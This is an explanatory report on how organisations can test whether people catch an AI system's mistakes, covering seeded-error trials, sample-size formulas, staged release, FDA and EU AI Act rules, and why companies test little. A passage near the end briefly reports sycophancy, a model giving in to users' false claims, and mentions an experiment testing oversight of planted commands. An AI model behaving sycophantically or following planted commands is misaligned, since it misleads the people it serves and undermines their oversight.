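The first loss arose partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and what a model needs. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other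 to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss occurred because people could not pick out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than a random pick from the models' suggestions.

The scoring may explain some of the gap between the models and the people. An answer counted as right if it contained any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Some users do benefit from a model's knowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model gave the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared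 with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to report, so an organisation can't assume that results from one group of users will hold for another.

Cheaper tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios. When a language model played the patient instead, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did, and its scores on each scenario were unrelated to theirs.

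Even results from testing the model may not hold for the product that staff will use. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions to the same OpenAI model through the ChatGPT website and through the developer interface. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points, and up to 21% of questions received inconsistent answers when repeated. The designer should therefore test the exact version, settings and screen the organisation plans to release.

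### Setting up the comparison

The participants should be people who will use the protocol, working on cases like their own and with their usual time limits and reference sources. To judge a new protocol for a fracture program, a hospital would compare four arms, all using the same X-rays:

| Arm | What happens | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | Doctors read plain X-rays | Which mistakes doctors would make without the program |
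| Program alone | The program's answers stand | Whether the doctor improves on the program |
| Current protocol | Doctors see the boxes immediately | How well the existing arrangement works |
| New protocol | Doctors record a diagnosis, then see the boxes | Whether the change helps |

The doctor-alone and program-alone arms are easy to leave out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends both, along with an arm that combines the person and the AI. Its guidance is for experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm, but the reasoning applies here too. A hospital needs the doctor-alone arm to tell whether the AI caused a mistake. If it skips the program-alone arm, which needs no participants, it may keep a review step that makes results worse.

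The hospital should randomly assign doctors, not cases, to the three arms that involve people. A doctor who has practised recording a first diagnosis may still form one mentally under the old protocol, which would make the difference between the two protocols harder to detect.

The seeded errors should cover the kinds of failure the designer expects, such as a missed fracture, a box on a healthy growth plate and a report that names the wrong bone. Real mistakes by the AI are better than invented ones because they are as plausible as the mistakes users will meet. The designer also has to separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, did this by preparing two versions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, one with a sound estimate of cancer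 risk and one with a misleading one. For each case, half of the 20 trainee radiologists saw one version and half saw the other.

Junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was misleading. For senior trainees, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The design rules out differences in case difficulty as the explanation for the juniors' 32-point gap. But nobody worked without an estimate, so part of the gap may reflect sound estimates helping rather than misleading ones hurting.

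### Choosing outcomes and a release threshold

The test should measure accuracy, time per case, the harm from each kind of mistake and the two reliance rates. These rates are how often people correct a wrong first answer after right advice, and how often they keep a right first answer after wrong advice. If a protocol shows the advice before people answer, the designer can instead compare how often they accept right and wrong advice. Reliance rates are not enough alone, and *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) warns that they can mislead when researchers use them to define the success of a clinical system.

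The organisation should write down its release threshold before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever outcome looks best. The threshold has to limit the loss of good advice as well as the acceptance of bad advice. For yes-or-no cases, where rejecting right advice always produces a wrong answer, the break-even point is:

largest acceptable fall in acceptance of right advice = fall in acceptance of wrong advice × (AI's error rate ÷ AI's accuracy) × harm ratio

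The harm ratio is the harm from accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm from rejecting a right one. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of real cases, the harm ratio is 10, and the new protocol lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points. The protocol then reduces total harm if it lowers acceptance of right advice by less than about 10.5 points. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the limit is about 4 points.

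For the first of these cases, the hospital might set this threshold:

- Acceptance of wrong advice falls by a statistically significant amount, and the best estimate of the fall is at least 20 points.
- The results rule out a fall of 10 points or more in acceptance of right advice.
- The typical case takes no more than 20% longer.
- No type of seeded error that could cause serious injury gets past more than a quarter of the doctors.

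The second condition needs care because a test that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose people accept 60% of wrong advice under the current protocol, and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). The number of independent observations in each arm is:

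*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.4 and *m* is their average, 0.5. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The result is about 97.

Showing 97 seeded errors to a handful of doctors would not be enough, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A trusting doctor may accept nearly all the errors and a sceptical one almost none. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 (a person's answers are no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (each person accepts every error or none). It raises the number of observations needed:

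observations per arm = *n* × [1 + (errors per person − 1) × intraclass correlation]

With six seeded errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each arm needs about 194 observations, or 33 people. The next table gives the number of people per arm for other values.

| Seeded errors per person | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
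| 1 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| 3 | 39 | 46 | 59 |
| 6 | 25 | **33** | 49 |
| 12 | 17 | 26 | 44 |

At a correlation of 0.2, doubling the errors from six to twelve means the test needs only seven fewer people, and it makes the test longer or the errors more conspicuous. The designer can estimate the correlation from a small pilot. The final analysis must also account for the correlation, as Atman and colleagues' analysis did, or the results will look more certain than they are.

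Several choices make the test larger. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 130 people per arm. Detecting the original 20-point fall with 95% power, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend when missing a real effect would be dangerous, takes 54 people. If the hospital measures how often doctors keep a correct first answer, it can use only the seeded errors where their first answer was correct. If that is half of the errors, six seeded errors yield about three observations per person, and the test needs 46 people per arm.

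Checking that people still accept good advice can take even more participants. Suppose each doctor also sees 24 correct answers from the AI and accepts 85% of them under both protocols. With the same correlation and power, and a one-sided 5% test, ruling out a 10-point fall in acceptance takes about 37 doctors per arm, but ruling out a 4-point fall takes about 230. A small test can therefore show that a protocol reduces over-reliance without showing whether it does more good than harm, especially when the AI is rarely wrong.

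### Why the results may not carry over to real work

Seeded errors usually make wrong advice far more common in a test than in real work. In the experiment by Atman and colleagues, about half the estimates were misleading. Suppose the AI's advice is wrong in 6 of the 30 cases in a hospital's test, and the new protocol lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points and acceptance of right advice by 2. For every 1,000 test cases, the protocol would prevent 40 mistakes and cause 16. In real work with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, it would prevent 4 mistakes per 1,000 cases and cause about 20. The designer should recalculate the test results using the AI's real error rate.

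That calculation assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, but they may not. The hospital could check by giving each doctor one seeded error among 50 cases. This would match a 2% error rate but require 97 doctors per arm.

People may also be more careful because they know somebody is testing them. Telling participants that the AI sometimes makes mistakes is fair, but telling them how many to expect would turn the test into a search for errors. Mixing the test cases into a normal day's workload, with the usual interruptions, should help. A test is also easier than real use in other ways. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and note that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of real symptoms.

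Many experiments use people who would never do the task at work. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a review presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that research on reliance largely fails to reproduce realistic decisions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online crowdworkers, about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Crowdworkers can help a designer find confusing instructions cheaply, but their reliance rates can't substitute for those of radiologists, who know more and have more to lose.

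### When behaviour changes with use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. The median trial had 89 people making 28 decisions each, and only 18.6% examined whether the algorithm's effect changed as people used it more. An AI tool did the first screening and data extraction, and one of the researchers then made many corrections, so the percentage is approximate.

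Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose that in week eight of a trial, staff who have never had the AI get 80% of cases right. Staff who first receive it that week get 86%, staff who have had it since week one get 82%, and staff who had it from week one but lost it that week get 77%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in week eight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, compared with never having the AI | 86 − 80 = +6 points |
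| Habituation | Continuous use, compared with first use | 82 − 86 = −4 points |
| Global | Continuous use, compared with never having the AI | 82 − 80 = +2 points |
| Skilling | AI just removed, compared with never having it | 77 − 80 = −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a trial measured only the global effect, researchers would see a small benefit but not that most of the initial gain had disappeared. The decline could mean that staff had begun to accept everything or to ignore everything. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Seeded errors would also help, because staff would accept more of them only if over-reliance were growing.

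To estimate all four effects at several points in time, they propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop using it at different times. An organisation that needs estimates for only one date can use the four groups in the example.

Turning the AI on for randomly chosen cases is simpler, but it can understate the effect of habit. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, continuous use makes people more likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the increase is 20 points and the AI is right 90% of the time. Following right advice more often then adds 18 points of accuracy, and following wrong advice more often subtracts 2, for a net gain of 16. If only half of each person's cases come with advice, the habit grows half as strong, and the trial misses 8 of those 16 points. It also underestimates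 how often regular users will follow wrong advice.

The double wedge needs many participants because it spreads them over many groups. In simulations of the same model, it estimated the global effect more accurately than the simpler trial only with at least about 175 people when the increase was 20 points, and about 833 when it was 10 points. The framework also assumes that the AI gives a single recommendation and does not change during the trial, so it does not directly cover chatbots.

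### From silent running to a limited release

An organisation can introduce a protocol in stages and stop at any of them. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the AI processes real cases but the staff handling them don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British example. The researchers hid the program's findings from clinicians, reviewed them afterwards and used the results to choose settings and prepare safety documents. Practice varies widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that healthcare has no formal guidance for this stage.

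Silent running provides much of what the later test needs: the AI's real error rate, a record of how staff perform without the AI, and genuine mistakes to use as seeded errors. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time will make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Silent running can't measure reliance, because staff don't see the AI's advice.

The test with seeded errors comes next, followed by a pilot with a few teams. For AI agents in pathology, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that this pilot include explicit human approval, restricted permissions and a fallback procedure that staff have already tested. If the organisation randomises when teams or individuals start, it can compare those who have started with those still waiting.

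A limited release is a poor way to discover rare, serious failures, so testers have to look for them first, using seeded errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the estimate favoured the model but could have been due to chance. The researchers calculate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

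Clinicians in the trial also under-relied on the model. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases. A release threshold for over-reliance alone would have missed this.

After full release, the organisation should continue monitoring by having someone check a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. It should also decide in advance what result would make it return to the old protocol. A change to the model, its instructions, the screen or the agent's permissions may invalidate the original test, so the organisation should consider repeating at least the affected part.

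### Seeding errors in live work

Silent running raises few ethical problems because the AI's output doesn't affect anyone's care. Such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. Seeding errors in live work is harder to justify, because the organisation deliberately gives its staff false information about a real person.

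The software may also fail to remove a seeded error in time. Suppose a company seeds 50 errors a week, reviewers accept 40% of them and the removal step fails once in 1,000 times. Reviewers would accept about 1,000 seeded errors a year, and about one would reach a customer. That may be tolerable for a $20 refund but not for a cancer diagnosis. A safer method is to insert a complete old case with a known answer and a seeded error, so that no current patient or customer depends on the result. Reviewing old cases still takes time away from current ones, so staff should not receive test cases during an emergency or when the queue is long.

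Staff should know that the organisation seeds errors, but not when, and should learn soon afterwards which ones they caught or missed. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, reviewers have a reason to protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which would increase under-reliance. In medicine or research, an ethics board should approve the plan, including how patients learn of it and when the seeding must stop. If the organisation can learn the same thing from a test outside live work, it should run that test instead.

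## Whether protocols are tested in practice

A company may test its AI thoroughly without finding out whether users will catch the AI's mistakes. Four questions help clarify what a published test shows. The table gives an example of each question for a program that looks for fractures on X-rays.

| Question | What a "yes" might look like |
|---|---|
| Did anyone test the model? | The program read 2,000 X-rays with known answers |
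| Did anyone test it with users? | Doctors read the same X-rays with and without the program |
| Did anyone compare the protocol with another? | Some doctors saw the boxes at once, others after recording a diagnosis |
| Did anyone measure outcomes? | Researchers checked whether the patients' injuries healed properly |

### What the public record on medical AI shows

Medicine has the best records, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI devices it has allowed onto the market and publishes summaries of the evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every device on the list up to 5 December 2025 and found registered trials for 34. Only three of the 34 were tested mainly on an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability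 to live normally. Another 28 were tested mainly on accuracy or some other indirect sign of benefit, and three on how they affected the work itself, such as its speed.

Other researchers have counted different things and reached very different totals. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* looked for any study of clinical performance, and Hayes (2025) reports its main result in *Study*. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for randomized trials and patient outcomes.

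| Count | Devices examined | What the researchers looked for | Devices that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* | 903 | A clinical performance study at the time of clearance | 505 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Data from a randomized trial | 6 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Reported patient outcomes | 3 |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | A registered trial | 34 |
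| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | A trial whose main outcome was patient-centred | 3 |

The figure of three in 1,357 concerns only the fourth question, about outcomes. Companies may have tested some of the other 1,354 devices on users before putting them on sale. For example, a company could have had 20 radiologists read 200 scans with and without its program, but the count would have included that study only if somebody had registered it as a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have missed companies' private tests.

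They could also have missed some outcome trials. They took trial numbers from the FDA's summaries and searched the medical literature for device names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Both searches might miss a trial like the Swedish one, whose key result was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. The team told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency also receives reports that it does not publish. But hospitals cannot read those reports when choosing a product.

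Not every device needs its own outcome trial. If earlier research has shown that finding a disease sooner helps patients, a good test may be enough to show that a program is useful, as long as the test includes doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not count how many companies had run such a test, or how many had compared two protocols.

### Recalls of devices without reported validation

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that missing evidence may matter. The study matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% began within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

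The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This association doesn't show that validation prevents recalls, because companies that validate their devices may also write better software. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. These companies' devices may also be more widely used, which would give people more chances to discover a fault. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for how many people used each device.

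Recalls are also a poor measure of over-reliance. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, which are faults in the device itself. If a fracture program is right as often as its maker promised, the company has no reason to recall it, even if doctors accept most of its mistakes.

### What a company must show to sell a device in the United States

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. An AI program can qualify as equivalent to a device that contains no AI. A device with nothing to compare it to goes through a more demanding review, and the riskiest devices need clinical evidence before approval.

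FDA clearance does not require a trial on patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues object that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next. For example, if the first fracture program had weak evidence, a second could enter the market by resembling it, and a third by resembling the second. The FDA can still ask for test results to show that two devices perform alike.

The evidence the FDA asks for depends on how doctors will use the program. The draft of its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) distinguishes the performance of the model alone from that of the "human-device team". For programs that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which measures how well doctors read scans with and without the program.

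A reader study can still hide over-reliance. Suppose doctors get 80 of 100 scans right alone and 85 with the program, which is wrong on ten of them. The doctors get six of those ten right alone, but only two with the program. In the overall score, the gains on the other 90 scans outweigh the four extra mistakes, so the program passes. The FDA could ask companies to report results separately for the scans the program gets wrong. This would take little extra work, because a company that has run a reader study already has the data.

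Many imaging programs don't need a reader study. Of 104 such products cleared between January 2016 and October 2023, 59% were for triage, meaning they flag suspicious scans so that a doctor will read them sooner. Another 19% marked possible problems on the image, and most of the rest gave a score or category to help with diagnosis. The core study for a triage program tests the program alone, on the theory that a doctor will read every scan anyway. But a doctor who knows that the program did not flag a scan may read it less carefully. The FDA has written to remind healthcare providers that triage programs for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

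### When the FDA expects tests of how people use a device

Companies may also have to submit a human-factors validation test, which checks whether people can use the finished device without making errors that could cause serious harm. The FDA issued final guidance on this in May 2026 and began applying it on 1 August. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, sets out the steps:

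1. Is this a change to an existing device? If not, go to step 3.
2. Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? If not, the company submits only a conclusion and a short summary.
3. Does the device involve critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly? For a changed device, are any of them new or affected? If not, the company explains why.
4. Given the interface's history, its complexity and the existing safeguards, should the company submit new test data? If so, it sends a full report. If not, it explains why.

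The fourth step, which was missing from the 2022 draft, lets some companies leave their test results out of their FDA submissions. These rules determine what a company submits, and it may have done more testing than that. FDA staff confirmed this in a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Lenz expects reviewers to ask for user study results even when a company thinks it need not submit them.

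In one example from the briefing, a company improves the algorithm in a program that detects growths in the gut but leaves the screen unchanged. The company needs to submit only the conclusion and summary, because nothing about the use of the device has changed. But the new algorithm may make different mistakes, and doctors who learned where the old one failed may look in the wrong places. If it makes fewer mistakes, they may also look less carefully. An identical screen is therefore weak evidence that people will rely on the program as they did before.

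Human-factors tests also tend to be small. The FDA's general guidance on them, from 2016, recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If none of the 15 accepts a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. Fifteen people are enough to discover that a button is confusing, because several of them would probably notice, but far too few to compare how often people accept wrong advice under two protocols. A doctor can also pass the test by understanding what a box on an X-ray means, yet still accept a box that is wrong.

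The FDA's 2025 draft came closer to addressing the problem. It warned that users may be unable to verify an AI's recommendations and that badly designed explanations could mislead them. For more complex devices, it suggested a clinical study of how users interpret the output and what they then do. The draft was still not final in May 2026. It was on the second of the FDA's two lists of guidance planned for the 2026 fiscal year, but the human-factors guidance was on the same list and was published.

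### Automation bias and software that escapes review

Some software for doctors is exempt from device review. Under US law, a program that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information and support the professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

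The FDA considers automation bias under the last condition. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, defines the term much as researchers do and describes both commission and omission errors. The agency reasons that the bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions remains a device. A program that estimates the risk of heart disease from blood pressure and smoking history may avoid review, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours may not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained where "time-critical" begins.

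The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and what is unknown about the patient. It says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. So a program can avoid FDA review because doctors are able to check its advice, even if no one has measured whether they do.

The trial in Pakistan gives good reason to measure it, because trained physicians who could check ChatGPT's advice against the case still did worse when the advice contained errors. A tool that lists possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and test results is similar to what they used and could fall outside device review if it met all four conditions.

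The rules for newer AI are not yet settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* says that the paper is not policy, or even draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) interprets it as a sign that the agency does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for these products.

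### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine. The provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

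Awareness is a weak safeguard: warning students about both kinds of error in the flight-simulator experiments did not reduce their omission errors.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than the shared monitoring that failed to help in Skitka's experiment. But the Act does not require either person to compare the faces before seeing the system's match, and if both see the match first, they may make the same mistake for the same reason.

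No provision explicitly requires providers to measure how often overseers catch errors. Article 9 comes closest. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to ensure through testing that the systems meet the Act's requirements for them. Those requirements include Article 14, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the provider must test whether oversight is effective. A provider could reply that it has complied by testing the stop button, training the users and writing clear instructions. The Act does not prescribe a method or a pass mark, and for most of the listed uses outside biometrics the provider assesses its own compliance. Technical standards could settle the matter by specifying a test with users.

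The original timetable applied these duties to most listed uses from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The proposed delay would change when providers must comply with Article 14, but would not specify what counts as proof that oversight works.

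### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green's first objection is that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies call for.

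The second objection, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe a reviewer will catch the mistakes can justify buying an algorithm they would otherwise have thought too unreliable or unfair. The reviewer is also a convenient person to blame. Suppose a welfare office uses a program that wrongly flags one claimant in ten for fraud, and gives its caseworkers two minutes to confirm each flag. When a family loses its income, the office can point out that a caseworker approved the decision, although the office chose the program and set the time limit.

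Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The welfare office, for example, would have to show that caseworkers with two minutes per flag catch an acceptable share of the false flags. If they didn't, the office would have to give them more time, fix the program or drop it.

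This reply is persuasive about errors. Some protocols do work, as the results from Swedish breast screening suggest, and a test can distinguish them from those that only look reassuring. The reply is less helpful when people object to a system's purpose. Even if a test showed that caseworkers catch 95% of false fraud flags, citizens might still not want the state to score them for fraud. Tests can also become a formality if the agency picks easy errors or sets its own pass mark, so Green wants someone outside the agency to examine the evidence.

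### What developers of general-purpose models publish

Chatbots mostly fall outside these arrangements. The FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, but a product's status depends on its intended use, and the developer of a general assistant can say it is not intended for diagnosis. Developers therefore largely decide whether such a model is tested with users.

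When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the tests they ran before release. These tests mainly address the first question, about the model. They may cover how often it invents facts, or whether it gives in when a user insists on something false, which is called sycophancy. Sycophancy tests are easy to confuse with tests for over-reliance, but they measure how often the model accepts a user's wrong answers, not how often users accept the model's. Even if a model rarely makes mistakes, its users could still accept nearly all the mistakes it does make.

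In its experiment with planted commands, Anthropic measured how users behaved and published the results. The experiment also addressed the third question, because it compared human approval, an automatic check, and the two together. But it covered one kind of error in one product, and the results supported a change the company wanted to make. A developer has less reason to publish a test that shows its users accepting its newest model's mistakes.

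Much of the other evidence comes from researchers who don't sell the models, such as Bean and colleagues. But independent studies come out late. For example, their trial of models from 2024 appeared in 2026. Only the developer, or someone it gives early access, can test a model with users before millions of people have it.

### Why companies don't test more

Companies have financial reasons not to test a device further once regulators clear it. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in medical AI start-ups reward regulatory milestones more than evidence of benefit, and that insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it helps patients. A company that spends two years on a trial can lose the market to one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Products would still reach doctors quickly, but companies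 could not delay the evidence indefinitely.

Cost is a strong argument against large outcome trials but a much weaker one against testing a protocol. Abulibdeh and colleagues want every device to go through a study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and then an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients. Even 2,000 may be too few. With 1,000 patients in each group, the rate of a harm would have to fall from 5% to about 2.6% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

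By comparison, a test of two protocols with 37 doctors in each group, and 30 cases per doctor at three minutes a case, would take about 111 hours of doctors' time. At $200 an hour, that is about $22,000, plus the cost of preparing the cases and recruiting the doctors. A company that can't afford to follow thousands of patients may well be able to afford this test.

Developers can also object that software changes so fast that the version tested in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. This is a problem for a three-year trial, but a company can keep a set of test cases and repeat a short user test after each major change. The FDA already lets companies agree with it in advance on a plan for changing an AI device and checking the result. That plan could include a user test whenever the model's pattern of errors changes.

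The variety of uses is harder to address, because no developer can test every combination of user and task. A general-purpose model may help one person write a poem and another choose a drug dose. The developer can test the common uses in which mistakes do the most harm and leave the rest to the organisations that adopt the model. A hospital, for example, knows its own staff, cases and time limits better than the developer. But many people use chatbots outside any organisation, and when they seek advice on health or money, the developer is probably the only party that can run the tests.

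Some companies would prefer to release a product and monitor it, although monitoring finds mistakes only after they have reached real patients or customers. These companies have a point, since the FDA accepts that testing before release may not control every risk when patients and working conditions change. But Potts and Sudhof found that users often give no sign that an AI has failed, so monitoring can't depend on complaints. The FDA generally doesn't require companies to submit a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices.

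Buyers can press vendors for evidence without waiting for regulators. A researcher who helped count the 1,357 devices advises hospitals to ask a vendor for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and to ask whom the trial excluded and whether its participants resembled the hospital's own patients. A buyer worried about over-reliance could also ask how accurate users were on the cases the AI got wrong, and how accurate people were on the same cases without the AI. A vendor that has run a reader study should be able to calculate both figures from data it already has.
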